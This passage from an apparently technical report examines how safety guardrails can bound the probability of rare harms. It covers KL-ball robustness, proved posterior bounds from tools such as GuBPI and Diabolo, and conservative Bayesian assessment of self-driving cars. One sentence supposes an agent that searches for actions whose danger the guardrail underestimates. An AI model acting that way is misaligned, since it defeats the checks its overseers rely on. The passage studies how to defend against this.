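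A negative λ gives the most favourable distribution in the same way. Watson and Holmes report the two expected losses as an interval. In the three-theory example with C = 0.01, the worst case around q has λ of about 23. It raises the weight of theory 2 from 0.091 to 0.134 and the average harm probability from 0.0027 to 0.0035. The most favourable distribution lowers the average harm probability to 0.0020.

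The intervals can also help to compare actions. An action is best under every distribution in the ball if its interval lies entirely below every other action's. Intervals often overlap, partly because each action has its own least favourable distribution. Watson and Holmes therefore also tilt by the difference in loss between two actions, to compare them under the same distribution.

### Choosing a breast cancer screening schedule

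Watson and Holmes apply the method to breast cancer screening. Their model simulates when a woman develops a tumour that a screen could detect, when the tumour begins to cause symptoms, and when she dies. They take 2,000 posterior samples of the model's parameters from an earlier analysis and simulate 10,000 times for each kind of event. A schedule sets the age at the first screen and the interval between screens. The loss is 0.001 for each screen and 1 for a cancer that screening fails to catch.

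Under the original posterior, the best schedule starts at age 59 and repeats every 15 months. Most simulated women never develop symptoms, so the expected loss comes mainly from about 10 percent of the probability. Watson and Holmes tilt the distribution at radii of about 0.008, 0.08 and 0.3, which are equivalent to moving 2, 5 and 10 percent of the probability respectively. The tilting shifts probability from women who stay healthy to women who develop symptoms. Even at small radii, a schedule that starts at 55 has a lower worst-case loss than the one that starts at 59.

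The leading schedules have almost the same expected loss, so this reversal increases expected loss only slightly. Watson and Holmes distinguish a fragile choice of action from a fragile estimate of loss, and in the screening problem only the choice is fragile. A fragile estimate matters for a guardrail, because a guardrail compares an estimate with a threshold.

The worst case is also a severe test. In a fictitious decision about funding a vaccine, taking the worst case within a very small KL radius reverses the preferred choice. When Watson and Holmes instead draw random distributions around the posterior, the original choice usually remains preferred. Random errors are a fair model when nobody is trying to exploit the computation, but the worst case is the better model if an agent searches for actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates.

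### A one-in-a-million harm

Safety claims often concern much rarer events than cancer. Suppose the computed average probability of harm is p = 10⁻⁶, and consider every distribution over theories and outcomes within C of the computed one. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, show that the worst case depends only on p. Any distribution in the ball multiplies the original probabilities by some factors. Averaging these factors separately over the harmful and the harmless outcomes leaves the probability of harm unchanged and cannot increase the divergence. It is then enough to find the largest harm probability w that satisfies

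w ln(w/p) + (1 − w) ln[(1 − w)/(1 − p)] ≤ C

For C = 0.01, the worst-case probability of harm is about 0.0016, nearly 1,600 times the original figure. KL divergence allows such a large increase because the logarithm of that factor, about 7.4, is weighted by the new probability, which is only 0.0016. To keep the worst case below 10⁻⁵, C can be at most about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The radius of 0.008, which moved 2 percent of the probability in the screening problem, would raise the probability of harm here to about 0.0013.

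0.0016 is also an upper limit if only the weights of the theories may change. The worst-case harm probability reaches this limit when harm is certain under theories with a total weight of 10⁻⁶ and impossible under all the others. If every theory gives a harm probability of exactly 10⁻⁶, reweighting the theories leaves the overall harm probability at 10⁻⁶.

A common approximation of the worst case is far too low for the one-in-a-million harm. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) interprets a small KL ball as a trade-off between the mean and the standard deviation of the cost, so the worst case is roughly the mean plus √(2C) standard deviations, where C is the ball's radius. For this harm, the approximation gives 0.00014, less than a tenth of the correct value, because a radius of 0.01 is not small compared with so rare an event.

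Papamichalis, Ruane and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models*, found the same effect in a simulation. A Bayesian test had to decide whether a network of 12,800 nodes was purely random or had two communities. Its average probability of error was 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, but the worst-case probability was 0.0019 with a constant KL radius. The worst case stayed at 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ only when the radius shrank exponentially with the size of the network.

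Other measures of distance give very different answers for the same harm. The table uses p = 10⁻⁶ throughout.

| Distance from the computed distribution | Worst case at radius 0.01 | Largest radius that keeps the worst case below 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KL divergence | 0.0016 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.00014 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Rényi divergence of order 10 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 |
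| Worst-case regret | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 |

A total variation ball allows a fixed amount of probability to move anywhere, so the worst case adds 0.01 however rare the harm is. The version of the chi-square divergence that Aigner-Horev and colleagues use is half the average squared deviation of the factors from 1. The standard-deviation shortcut is exact for this divergence.

The Rényi divergence of order α is calculated by raising the factors to the power α, averaging them, taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) lists KL divergence and worst-case regret as special cases of this family. Worst-case regret is the logarithm of the largest factor, so a radius of 0.01 limits every increase to about 1 percent. In *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013)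 use the family to derive bounds that remain informative as events become rarer, and suggest applying these bounds to a tractable model to bound the tail of an intractable one.

The tighter results need stronger evidence. Using the last row of the table requires showing that no event is much more probable under P than under q. This condition resembles the ratio guarantee of Mangoubi and Vishnoi, which is available only for a narrow class of distributions.

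*Wasserstein distance* does not fit in the table because it depends on a notion of distance between theories or outcomes. It is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into another, where each movement is measured as the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. A radius of 0.01 allows 1 percent of the probability to travel a distance of 1, or 10 percent to travel a distance of 0.1. The effect on a rare harm therefore depends on how close the harmful cases are to the likely ones, and the analyst has to define closeness.

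### A theory with no weight stays at zero

Tilting multiplies each theory's weight by a factor, so a theory with zero weight stays at zero. In the three-theory example, q gives theory 3 zero weight, and so does every distribution in any KL ball around q. The next table shows the worst-case average around the exact posterior and around q.

| Radius C | Worst case around P | Worst case around q |
|---|---|---|
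| 0 | 0.0087 | 0.0027 |
| 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.0035 |
| 0.1 | 0.051 | 0.0056 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

The worst case over a ball around q never exceeds 0.02, the harm probability under theory 2. With a small radius, it is below even the exact average of 0.0087. KL(P ‖ q) is infinite, so P lies outside every ball of this kind. Aigner-Horev and colleagues note that the same restriction applies to the whole class of divergences they study, so an event with probability zero at the centre has probability zero throughout the ball.

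A total variation ball has no such restriction. A ball of radius 0.01 includes the distribution that moves 0.01 of the weight from theory 1 to an omitted theory that predicts certain harm, which gives the same ceiling of 0.0127 on the exact average as before. This calculation doesn't require finding theory 3, because no harm probability can exceed 1. A Wasserstein ball can also include distributions that give weight to omitted theories, provided someone can specify how far those theories are from the ones already found.

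Reversing the KL divergence, an option Watson and Holmes discuss in an appendix, also helps. The ball then contains every π with KL(q ‖ π) ≤ C. In the example, a radius just above 0.01 is enough to include P, and the worst case over the three theories is then about 0.0087. Variational inference minimises the divergence in this direction, so a proved upper bound on its final value would define such a ball. But for rare events, the reversed ball is about as pessimistic as total variation. At a radius of 0.01, it raises the probability of the one-in-a-million harm to about 0.01.

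In practice, the numerical method decides what a ball can contain. Watson and Holmes compute even the reversed ball by reweighting samples from q, which removes its advantage. Papamichalis and colleagues set out the usual procedure for the ordinary KL ball, starting from samples with weights that sum to 1:

1. Compute the loss L for each sample.
2. Find the λ that minimises (C + ln Z_λ) / λ, where Z_λ is now a weighted sum over the samples.
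3. Multiply each sample's weight by exp(λL) and rescale.
4. Average the losses with the new weights.

The procedure takes little computation and works with samples from any source, including a variational approximation. Its result is an average of the losses in the sample, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and no choice of C can correct for a dangerous theory that the samples miss.

One experiment by Papamichalis and colleagues shows both the benefit and the limit. They simulated networks in which some nodes have far more connections than others, then fitted a model that ignores this variation. The rule was to intervene if a measure of how easily an epidemic spreads had more than a 20 percent chance of exceeding a threshold. The true chance was 67 percent, but the fitted posterior gave 2 percent.

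A radius of about 0.3 is enough to raise a probability of 2 percent to 20 percent under the two-outcome formula. In the experiments, moderate radii reduced the losses from failing to intervene. But the experimenters had first lowered the threshold from 10.27 to 10.04 to keep it within the range of the fitted posterior. They explain that tilting "cannot create support" where the original posterior has almost none. If the threshold had been above every sample, the rule would not have recommended intervening at any radius.

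### Putting the ball around the outcomes

The result changes if the ball surrounds the predicted distribution over outcomes instead of the distribution over theories. Without theory 3, q still gives harm a probability of 0.0027, because harm is possible under both theories 1 and 2. The two-outcome formula with C = 0.01 raises this to about 0.013, which covers the exact average even though q omits the theory that contributes most of that average. Raising the bound to 0.6, the probability of harm under theory 3, would take a radius of about 2.9.

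Distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for the decision with the best worst case over an ambiguity set, often works with outcomes in this way. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* takes the worst case around each theory's predictions and averages the results over the posterior. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, instead build a single ambiguity set from the posterior. The set contains either the distributions close to the posterior's average prediction or, in a second version, those whose average divergence from the individual theories' predictions is small.

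Under certain conditions, both versions reduce to an ordinary optimisation problem that can be solved with samples. Dellaporta and colleagues report better results than the earlier Bayesian method on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before learning the demand. On a portfolio problem, their method was about as robust as the earlier one and faster to solve.

A ball around the predicted distribution of outcomes can cover some misspecification as well as inference error, because the true distribution can lie in the ball without matching any theory. But if every theory with positive weight rules out some kind of harm, a KL ball leaves the probability of that harm at zero.

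### Narrow posteriors and false robustness

Robert and Rousseau (2016) object in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks* that a KL ball of fixed radius can give a "fake impression of robustness" when there is a lot of data. The posterior is then very narrow, and so is the ball around it, even if the model is badly wrong.

Their example is a normal posterior with variance v/n, where n is the number of observations, and the loss is the squared error of the posterior mean. With a ball of radius C = 0.01, the worst-case expected loss is about 1.21 v/n for every n. If v = 1 and n is a million, that worst case is 0.0000012. But if the model's flaws have put the estimate off by 0.5, the actual squared error is 0.25. A ball would need a radius of 125,000 to contain an equally narrow distribution centred on the right answer. With only 100 observations, it would need a radius of 12.5.

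The objection is serious for misspecification, but less so for inference error. If KL(P ‖ q) is proven to be at most C, the ball contains the exact posterior however narrow both distributions are. The worst case over the ball then bounds the average under the exact posterior, though that posterior may still be far from the truth.

Enlarging the ball as data accumulate can make the result useless. In the network test of Papamichalis and colleagues, a radius proportional to the number of nodes pushed the worst-case error probability to about 1. Robert and Rousseau suggest that neighbourhoods based on absolute differences in probability, as in total variation, might behave differently, though they are far from sure. Such neighbourhoods do behave differently for a loss between 0 and 1, since a total variation ball of radius 0.01 can add up to 0.01 to the expected loss however narrow the posterior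 is. That protects against misplacing up to 1 percent of the posterior weight, but a misspecified model with a million observations may put nearly all its weight in the wrong place.

Grünwald (2016), in *Contextuality of Misspecification and Data-Dependent Losses*, agrees with Watson and Holmes that a wrong model can be adequate for one prediction and grossly inadequate for another, which supports tying the test to a particular loss. He also discusses posteriors that multiply the likelihood by an exponentiated loss, much as tilting does, and argues that Watson and Holmes do not really explain why such posteriors work well in practice.

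### Choosing the radius

Watson and Holmes call the choice of C an open problem. They suggest looking at the tilted weights as C grows and stopping before a few samples dominate. As an upper limit, they propose the radius at which 1 percent of the samples carry 99 percent of the weight. If the weight is spread evenly within each group, that radius is about 4.5, and the worst-case probability of the one-in-a-million harm would be 0.37. Robert and Rousseau warn that such weights can have infinite variance, so their spread in a finite sample may be a poor guide.

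The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a more principled method. They set C so that a statistical test between the reference model and the worst-case model, run on the available data, would pick the wrong one at a chosen rate. Watson and Holmes point out that this rate can be hard to choose. The method also measures how well data can tell the two models apart, not how large the inference error is.

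Papamichalis and colleagues usually set the radius C so that the worst case exceeds the original risk by 10 to 20 percent. For squared error the increase is roughly 2√C, so C lies between 0.0025 and 0.01. For the one-in-a-million harm, a 20 percent increase corresponds to a radius of 2 × 10⁻⁸. They choose the safety margin first and derive the radius from it, so the margin does not measure how wrong q is.

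An analyst can also report the radius at which the decision would change, without choosing C. Papamichalis and colleagues did this for 124 brain scans, where they had to decide whether a network model should have two or three groups of regions. The median switching radius was 0.112, and they concluded that relatively small changes to the posterior could reverse the choice in roughly half the scans.

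A guardrail could report the same quantity. In the three-theory example, the worst case around q reaches a threshold of 0.005 at a radius of about 0.065. It never reaches a threshold of 0.05, so the action would seem safe against any error in the weights, even though the probability of harm under theory 3 is 0.6.

Robert and Rousseau would rather define the neighbourhood through quantities that people understand, for example by limiting how far a particular estimate may move. They also suggest including only posteriors that can predict the observed data, which is similar to the likelihood test of Kirschner and colleagues.

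A proved upper bound on KL(P ‖ q) would give C directly. For the one-in-a-million harm and a ceiling of 10⁻⁵, that bound would have to be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ or lower.

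## Posterior bounds that a computer can prove

For some models, a computer can find an interval and prove that it contains the exact posterior probability of harm. This doesn't require knowing how far q is from P or choosing the radius of an ambiguity set. Someone first has to write the model as a *probabilistic program*, which is ordinary code with two extra instructions. One draws a random number from the prior, and the other weights the run by the likelihood of the data given that run's draws. The posterior probability of an event is the share of the total weight held by runs in which the event happens.

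*Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) describes GuBPI, a tool that computes such intervals for programs with continuous random numbers and recursion. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) presents Diabolo, a faster tool for programs whose variables are whole numbers.

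### Splitting the runs into regions

The random numbers that a program draws determine everything else about a run. GuBPI uses this to cover all possible runs, in five steps:

1. It follows both sides of every branch in the code and records the conditions under which a run takes each path.
2. On each path, it cuts the range of every random number into intervals. One interval per random number makes a region, whose volume is the prior probability that a run falls inside it.
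3. It calculates with whole intervals instead of single numbers. This gives the range of outcomes in the region, and a lower and an upper limit on the weight of any run there.
4. For a lower limit on the total weight of harmful runs, L(harm), it adds up volume times lowest weight over the regions where harm is certain. For an upper limit, U(harm), it adds up volume times highest weight over the regions where harm is possible.
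5. If a run recurses more deeply than the user allows, it replaces the remaining code with an interval that covers every result and weight the code could produce.

The same sums give L(no harm) and U(no harm). If the harmful runs have an exact total weight of H and the harmless ones S, the posterior probability of harm is H / (H + S). This fraction rises with H and falls with S, so

P(harm | D) ≤ U(harm) / (U(harm) + L(no harm))

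Swapping L and U gives the lower end of the interval.

Suppose a machine fails with an unknown probability p, which the program draws uniformly between 0 and 1. After ten trials without a failure, a run has the weight (1 − p)¹⁰. We want the posterior probability that p exceeds 0.5. If we divide the range of p into ten equal regions, the one from 0.5 to 0.6 has a volume of 0.1 and weights between about 0.0001 and 0.001. Combining the bounds from all ten regions proves that the posterior probability lies between 0.00007 and 0.0022. A hundred regions narrow the interval to between 0.00041 and 0.00057, which contains the exact value of 0.00049.

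Beutner and colleagues prove that the interval always contains the true posterior probability. They also prove that it can become as narrow as desired, provided the program finishes with probability 1 and meets some conditions on how it uses its random numbers. One condition is needed because interval arithmetic loses information when the same number appears twice. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives the range from −1 to 1 for x − x, although the result is always 0.

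Precise bounds require much more computation as programs grow. If a program draws ten random numbers and the range of each is split into a hundred intervals, there are 10²⁰ regions. The number of paths can also grow exponentially with the number of branches.

### Unexplored runs count as harmful

An analysis that stops early leaves some runs unexplored. Any of them might be harmful, so U(harm) must include their highest possible total weight. Suppose the tool has found harmful runs with a total weight of 10⁻⁶ and safe runs with a total weight of 0.01, and has proved that the remaining runs weigh at most 10⁻⁴ in total. U(harm) is then 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴ = 0.000101, and the harm bound is 0.000101 / (0.000101 + 0.01), or about 1 percent.

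| Highest possible unexplored weight | Bound on the posterior probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.010 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0011 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0002 |
| 0 | 0.0001 |

The runs the tool has examined give an estimate of only 0.01 percent. The other 99 percent of the first bound comes from runs about which the tool has almost no information. A sampler that missed those runs would report about 0.01 percent without any warning.

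The unexplored weight has to be small compared with the total weight, which is P(D), the probability of the data. This gets harder as data accumulate. Any particular sequence of 100 fair coin flips, for example, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. If 0.01 percent of the prior is unexplored and the tool has proved only that no run weighs more than 1, the bound on harm is practically 1. The tool then needs a proof that the unexplored runs also fit the data badly. If the weights are probability densities, they can exceed 1, and Beutner and colleagues point out that the total on unexplored paths can be unbounded.

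The interval also bounds only the exact posterior average, which can be far below the true probability of harm. But the same method can bound each theory's posterior separately, and a guardrail could keep every theory whose upper limit is at least α. This gives the same guarantee as an exactly computed plausible set, under the same condition on α. The unexplored runs must have a posterior share below α, or the true theory might be among them. For α = 10⁻⁸ and a total weight of 0.01, the unexplored weight must be below 10⁻¹⁰, a million times less than in the first row of the table.

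### Loops with no fixed length

Diabolo accepts only observations that a run either matches or contradicts, so each run's weight is 0 or 1. The unexplored weight therefore cannot exceed the prior probability the tool has not yet accounted for, which Zaiser and colleagues call the *residual mass*.

They illustrate it with a puzzle in which someone throws a die until a six appears, and all the throws turn out to be even. After two throws, a run has included an odd number and been ruled out with probability 2/3, finished at the first throw with probability 1/6, or finished at the second with probability 1/18. The remaining 1/9 is the residual mass. The formula above then puts the posterior probability that there was only one throw between 1/2 and 5/6, and the exact value is 2/3. Each further throw divides the residual mass by three, so after nine throws the interval is 0.0002 wide.

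The residual mass cannot limit an average such as the expected number of throws, because a tiny unexplored probability might belong to enormous numbers. For this, Diabolo looks for a distribution ν that is at least as large everywhere as the distribution at the start of the loop, and that one pass through the loop shrinks by at least a factor c below 1. The weight over all passes is then at most

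ν (1 + c + c² + …) = ν / (1 − c)

A numerical optimiser computes a candidate ν, and Diabolo checks it with exact fractions, so an error in the optimiser cannot produce a false bound. In tests on 43 programs with loops, this method found a bound for 37, each within about three seconds. No bound of the required shape exists for another five, and the remaining program ran out of time.

### Run times and interval widths

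The table gives some of the published results. The intervals for GuBPI concern probabilities, and those for Diabolo concern expected values.

| Tool and problem | Run time | Proved interval |
|---|---|---|
| GuBPI, 18 probability queries | 0.2 to 124 seconds | At most 0.0002 wide for 14 of them; the widest is 0.87 to 0.97 |
| Diabolo, die puzzle | 0.15 seconds | 1.499 to 1.501 (exact: 1.5) |
| Diabolo, random walk in one dimension | 1.5 seconds | 1.999 to 2.542 (exact: 2) |
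| Diabolo, random walk in three dimensions | 290 seconds | 9.4 to 685,000 |
| Diabolo, a program with a very small expected value | 0.6 seconds | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ (exact: 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰) |

The last row is encouraging for rare harms because it gives a bound that no practical amount of plain sampling could establish. The probability that a whole-number variable is not zero cannot exceed its expected value, so the interval in that row proves that this probability is at most 1.5 in a billion.

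Size is a greater obstacle than rarity. One of the test programs models a protocol that lets a group of computers recover from errors. Bounding its expected value took Diabolo 1.7 seconds with three computers and 121 seconds with four. With five, the calculation exceeded the five-minute limit. A world model for a general-purpose AI agent would be far larger than any of these programs.

When Diabolo only has to bound probabilities, it is much faster than GuBPI on the programs that both accept. On the die puzzle, it took 0.0008 seconds, while GuBPI took 156 seconds. For continuous distributions, Wang's *Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving* (2023) obtained bounds that were comparable to GuBPI's or tighter, and did so in less time. *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (2025) extends posterior inference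 from a program's result to its whole run. This suits safety, which often depends on whether a system ever enters a dangerous state.

### Catching a wrong sampler

Guaranteed bounds have already exposed a faulty sampler. Beutner and colleagues use a problem in which a pedestrian is lost between 0 and 3 km from home. He repeatedly walks a random distance of up to 1 km in a random direction until he gets home. His step counter then shows a total of about 1.1 km, and the task is to infer where he started.

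Two standard algorithms, importance sampling and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, gave clearly different answers. Importance sampling weights runs drawn from the prior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is an MCMC method that uses gradients, and it was run in the widely used software Pyro, where it took about an hour. GuBPI's bounds took 84 minutes to compute and ruled out Pyro's answer, while the importance samples stayed within them. A statistical test that repeats the inference on simulated data was still inconclusive after 32 hours.

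Zaiser and colleagues later traced the error, which more samples would not have fixed, to an undocumented assumption. Pyro's algorithm seems to require every run to draw the same number of random numbers, but here the number depends on how long the pedestrian walks.

GuBPI also detected that a sampler had missed one of two peaks in a mixture model. This took 39 seconds in one dimension, compared with an hour for the statistical test. In two dimensions it took four hours, compared with 1.5 hours for the test, and in higher dimensions the test was clearly the better choice.

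Tools that compute bounds can also be wrong, because a theorem about a method does not guarantee that the software follows the method. On at least three of the 18 probability queries, GuBPI's interval did not overlap with the one from an earlier tool. In one case, GuBPI gave about 0.0003 and the earlier tool gave 0.55 to 0.56. A million simulated runs were consistent with GuBPI's result.

### Cheaper checks that prove less

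Variational inference can handle much larger models, and Huggins and colleagues bound its error with two quantities. One is the lower bound on ln P(D) that variational inference maximises, known as the ELBO. The other is an upper bound called the CUBO, which depends on the average squared ratio of likelihood times prior to q. Twice the gap between them limits the divergence in the direction that an ambiguity set needs:

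KL(P ‖ q) ≤ 2 (CUBO − ELBO)

In a standard example, which estimates the effect of a treatment at eight schools, this bound was 1.6. For a harm estimated at one in a million, a KL ball of that radius allows a probability as high as about 0.15. The best approximation in a simpler regression problem had a bound of 0.006, which still allows a probability of about 0.001. The bounds on posterior means were also loose. In the eight schools example, the bound on the error was 15, while the actual error was 0.14.

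The more serious weakness is that both quantities are estimated from samples of q. Suppose q gives theory 3 a weight of 10⁻⁹ instead of zero. The correct value of 2 (CUBO − ELBO) is then above 11, almost entirely because of theory 3. But there is a 99.9 percent chance that a million samples from q will include only theories 1 and 2. The ratio is the same for both, so the estimated bound is then zero. Huggins and colleagues note that standard inequalities can turn the estimates into bounds that hold with high probability. These inequalities require a limit on how large or variable the ratio can be, and that limit cannot be determined from the samples.

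Neural networks trained to approximate posteriors have a similar problem. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) studies a sampler that uses such networks to update parameters in turn. After t rounds, the error in any posterior probability is at most √(tD/2), where D is the networks' KL error averaged over the posterior. With D = 0.0002, the error after 100 rounds is at most 0.1. But D can be large even when the average error in training is small, because the posterior may concentrate on cases that the networks approximate poorly.

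*Bidirectional Monte Carlo*, which Roger Grosse and colleagues introduced in 2015, estimates ln P(D) with two sets of simulations. One set starts from the prior and moves gradually towards the posterior, and it tends to underestimate the value. The other starts from an exact posterior sample and moves back towards the prior, and it tends to overestimate the value. The true value lies between the two estimates with high probability, and the average gap between them is an upper bound on the sampler's average divergence from the posterior. Exact posterior samples are usually available only for simulated data, where the parameters that generated the data are one such sample. If theory 3 has a posterior of 1 percent, only one exact sample in a hundred comes from it, so a few runs with a small gap are weak evidence of whether the sampler would find it.

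*AIDE* (2017), by Marco Cusumano-Towner and Vikash Mansinghka, estimates the divergence between the outputs of two inference algorithms, so it can compare a fast algorithm with a slow, trusted one on real data. But the estimate can be small if both algorithms miss theory 3.

| Method | What it limits | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| GuBPI and Diabolo | The exact posterior probability, with certainty | The software is correct |
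| Validated variational inference | Errors in means and spreads, and KL(P ‖ q) | Samples from q give accurate estimates of the ELBO and CUBO |
| Bidirectional Monte Carlo | A sampler's average divergence on simulated data | The sampler behaves similarly on the real data |
| AIDE | The divergence between two algorithms | The trusted algorithm is accurate |

All four also assume that the model is right. For some restricted problems, other methods give more assurance than these checks but less than a full proof. *Regional summaries of Bayesian model uncertainty* (2026) bounds the posterior weight that a search over models has omitted. The bound holds with a chosen probability if the limits used for each region are valid, but it does not account for rounding error. For linear inverse problems, which reconstruct an unknown quantity from indirect measurements, *Data-informed posterior approximation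 for Bayesian linear inverse problems* (2026) derives an error bound that takes almost no computation to update during the calculation.

### What cheaper machine-checked proofs could change

In 2026, AI made it much cheaper to check mathematical proofs by computer. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) uses language model agents to translate the proofs in statistics papers into Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program checks every step. Experts can take weeks to translate one paper. On three short test papers with four to six results each, the agents took 71 to 82 minutes and cost $9.85 to $14.74 per paper.

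The agents also checked a published paper on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and found that one of its corollaries covers cases in which a condition of the underlying theorem fails. The paper's published correction, which the agents had not seen, describes the same cases. Such errors matter because theorems about how fast a Markov chain mixes could also provide a certificate. Perfect simulation, which draws exact posterior samples, is another possible route.

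Making proofs easier to produce could help most with results that need proving only once. For example, a verified version of GuBPI would remove the doubt that arises when two tools disagree. Zar is a precedent. It turns discrete probabilistic programs into samplers whose correctness a proof assistant has checked. AI could also propose limits on the weight of unexplored runs, or distributions ν for loops where a numerical optimiser fails to find one. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because a checker would reject a faulty proposal.

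However, a proof that takes little compute doesn't make the bound tighter. If the best provable limit on the unexplored weight is 10⁻⁴, the harm bound in the example stays at 1 percent. Posterior inference is also NP-hard in general, even to approximate, so some programs will probably remain intractable for every method. A guardrail also needs a new bound whenever the data or the proposed action changes. A general theorem can be reused, but the calculation for each case has to finish before the agent acts.

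A proof can also establish the wrong statement. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), which formalises a probability textbook, warns that Lean checks a statement only relative to its definitions and assumptions. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026) shows that common rules for handling observations of probability zero, such as exact values of a continuous quantity, can produce statistically unsound posteriors. A tool that follows such a rule could therefore prove an interval for the wrong posterior.

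These proofs also cannot detect misspecification. The unexplored weight covers only runs that the program allows, so even a complete analysis does not account for a theory that the program leaves out. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that language models write world models as programs for a verifier to check. This could greatly increase the supply of programs to analyse, but the same limit would apply to them.

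## Worst-case priors in the safety assessment of autonomous vehicles

When a model has only one unknown number, exact inference takes a few lines of algebra, and the weak point is the prior. In *conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI), an assessor states only what the evidence supports about the prior, and the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion that any prior consistent with those statements could give. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and colleagues introduced CBI in 2011 for safety-critical software, such as the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving cars.

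The unknown is x, the probability that a car causes a fatality in any given mile. Each possible value of x is a theory under which the probability of harm in a mile of driving is x.

### Why the prior decides the answer

In the United States in 2013, the fatality rate for human drivers was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Suppose a self-driving car covers 10 million miles without a fatality. A car as dangerous as a human driver would do this about 90 percent of the time, so the record is only weak evidence that the car is safer than a human driver.

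The confidence that this car is at least as safe as a human driver therefore depends almost entirely on the prior. If every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the confidence after 10 million miles is 10 percent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard default, gives 36 percent. A prior that puts 90 percent of its weight on the car being a hundred times safer than a human driver, and the rest on it being slightly less safe than one, gives 91 percent.

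With many failures on record, the uniform and Jeffreys priors would give nearly the same answer, because the data would outweigh the difference between them. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* that the usual convenient priors assume this much data, which is rarely available for safety-critical systems. After a catastrophic failure, engineers normally redesign the system, so the old record no longer applies. Only failure-free data accumulate, and standard estimators then become very optimistic.

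Assessors have some evidence about a car's safety before testing starts. The car may have a simple subsystem that brings it to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Simulations and the later history of similar systems also help. Such evidence might support a statement like "I am 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". It does not support a complete probability distribution over all possible rates, because specifying one would add beliefs that nobody holds.

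Companies also publish plenty of data on disengagements, in which a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues advise against using them to measure safety. As a car improves, its driver may become less alert and intervene less often when needed. A downward trend in disengagements also doesn't show that the latest software update was an improvement.

### Using a class of priors

The idea of working with many priors at once comes from robust Bayesian statistics. *Robust Bayes and empirical Bayes analysis with ε-contaminated priors* (1986), by Berger and Berliner, assumes only that a person's beliefs pick out a class of possible priors, and looks for conclusions that change little across the class. An *ε-contamination class* contains every prior of the form

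π = (1 − ε) π₀ + ε Q

Here π₀ is the analyst's best guess at the prior, ε is the share of it that the analyst distrusts, and Q can be any distribution, or any from a chosen family. With ε = 0.1, for example, Q carries a tenth of the prior weight.

CBI usually needs no best guess π₀, because the assessor fixes only the total probability of one or more ranges and leaves its distribution within each range open. Its aim also differs slightly from that of robust analysis. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains that a robust analysis examines the gap between the highest and lowest answers, whereas a conservative one checks only whether the worst answer is acceptable. CBI works with a set of priors, each of which Bayes' rule updates exactly, while Watson and Holmes draw their ambiguity sets around a computed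 posterior.

### The worst-case two-point prior

Suppose the assessor claims only that the failure rate x is at most e with probability t. The car then drives n miles without a failure, and the assessor wants to know how confident to be that x is at most p, where p is larger than e.

If the outcomes of different miles are independent, a car with failure rate x per mile completes n miles without failure with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. Let A be the sum of prior times likelihood over all rates up to p, and B the same sum over all rates above p. The posterior confidence that the failure rate is at most p is A / (A + B), so the worst prior makes A as small and B as large as possible.

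The likelihood falls as x rises. A prior weight of t lies at or below e, where the likelihood is at least (1 − e)ⁿ, so A is at least t(1 − e)ⁿ. At most 1 − t of the weight lies above p, where the likelihood is below (1 − p)ⁿ, so B is at most (1 − t)(1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore

confidence that x ≤ p is at least t(1 − e)ⁿ / [t(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − t)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This bound cannot be improved, because a prior with weight t exactly at e and weight 1 − t just above p comes as close to it as we like. Under this *two-point prior*, a car is either barely good enough or slightly too dangerous, which makes the two cases as hard as possible to tell apart by driving. This prior is also the worst member of the ε-contamination class in which π₀ puts all its weight on e and ε is 1 − t.

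For example, let t = 0.9, e = 10⁻⁷ and p = 10⁻⁶, and suppose the car drives a million miles without failing. The two likelihoods are about 0.905 and 0.368. Multiplying by the prior weights gives 0.814 and 0.037, so the confidence is at least 0.814 / 0.851, or about 0.957. The million miles raise the odds that the car meets the target from 9:1 to about 22:1.

The same prior knowledge does not support any target stricter than e, however far the car drives, because all of the prior weight t might lie exactly at e. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a strength, since the assessor never claimed to know anything about lower rates.

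### How many miles

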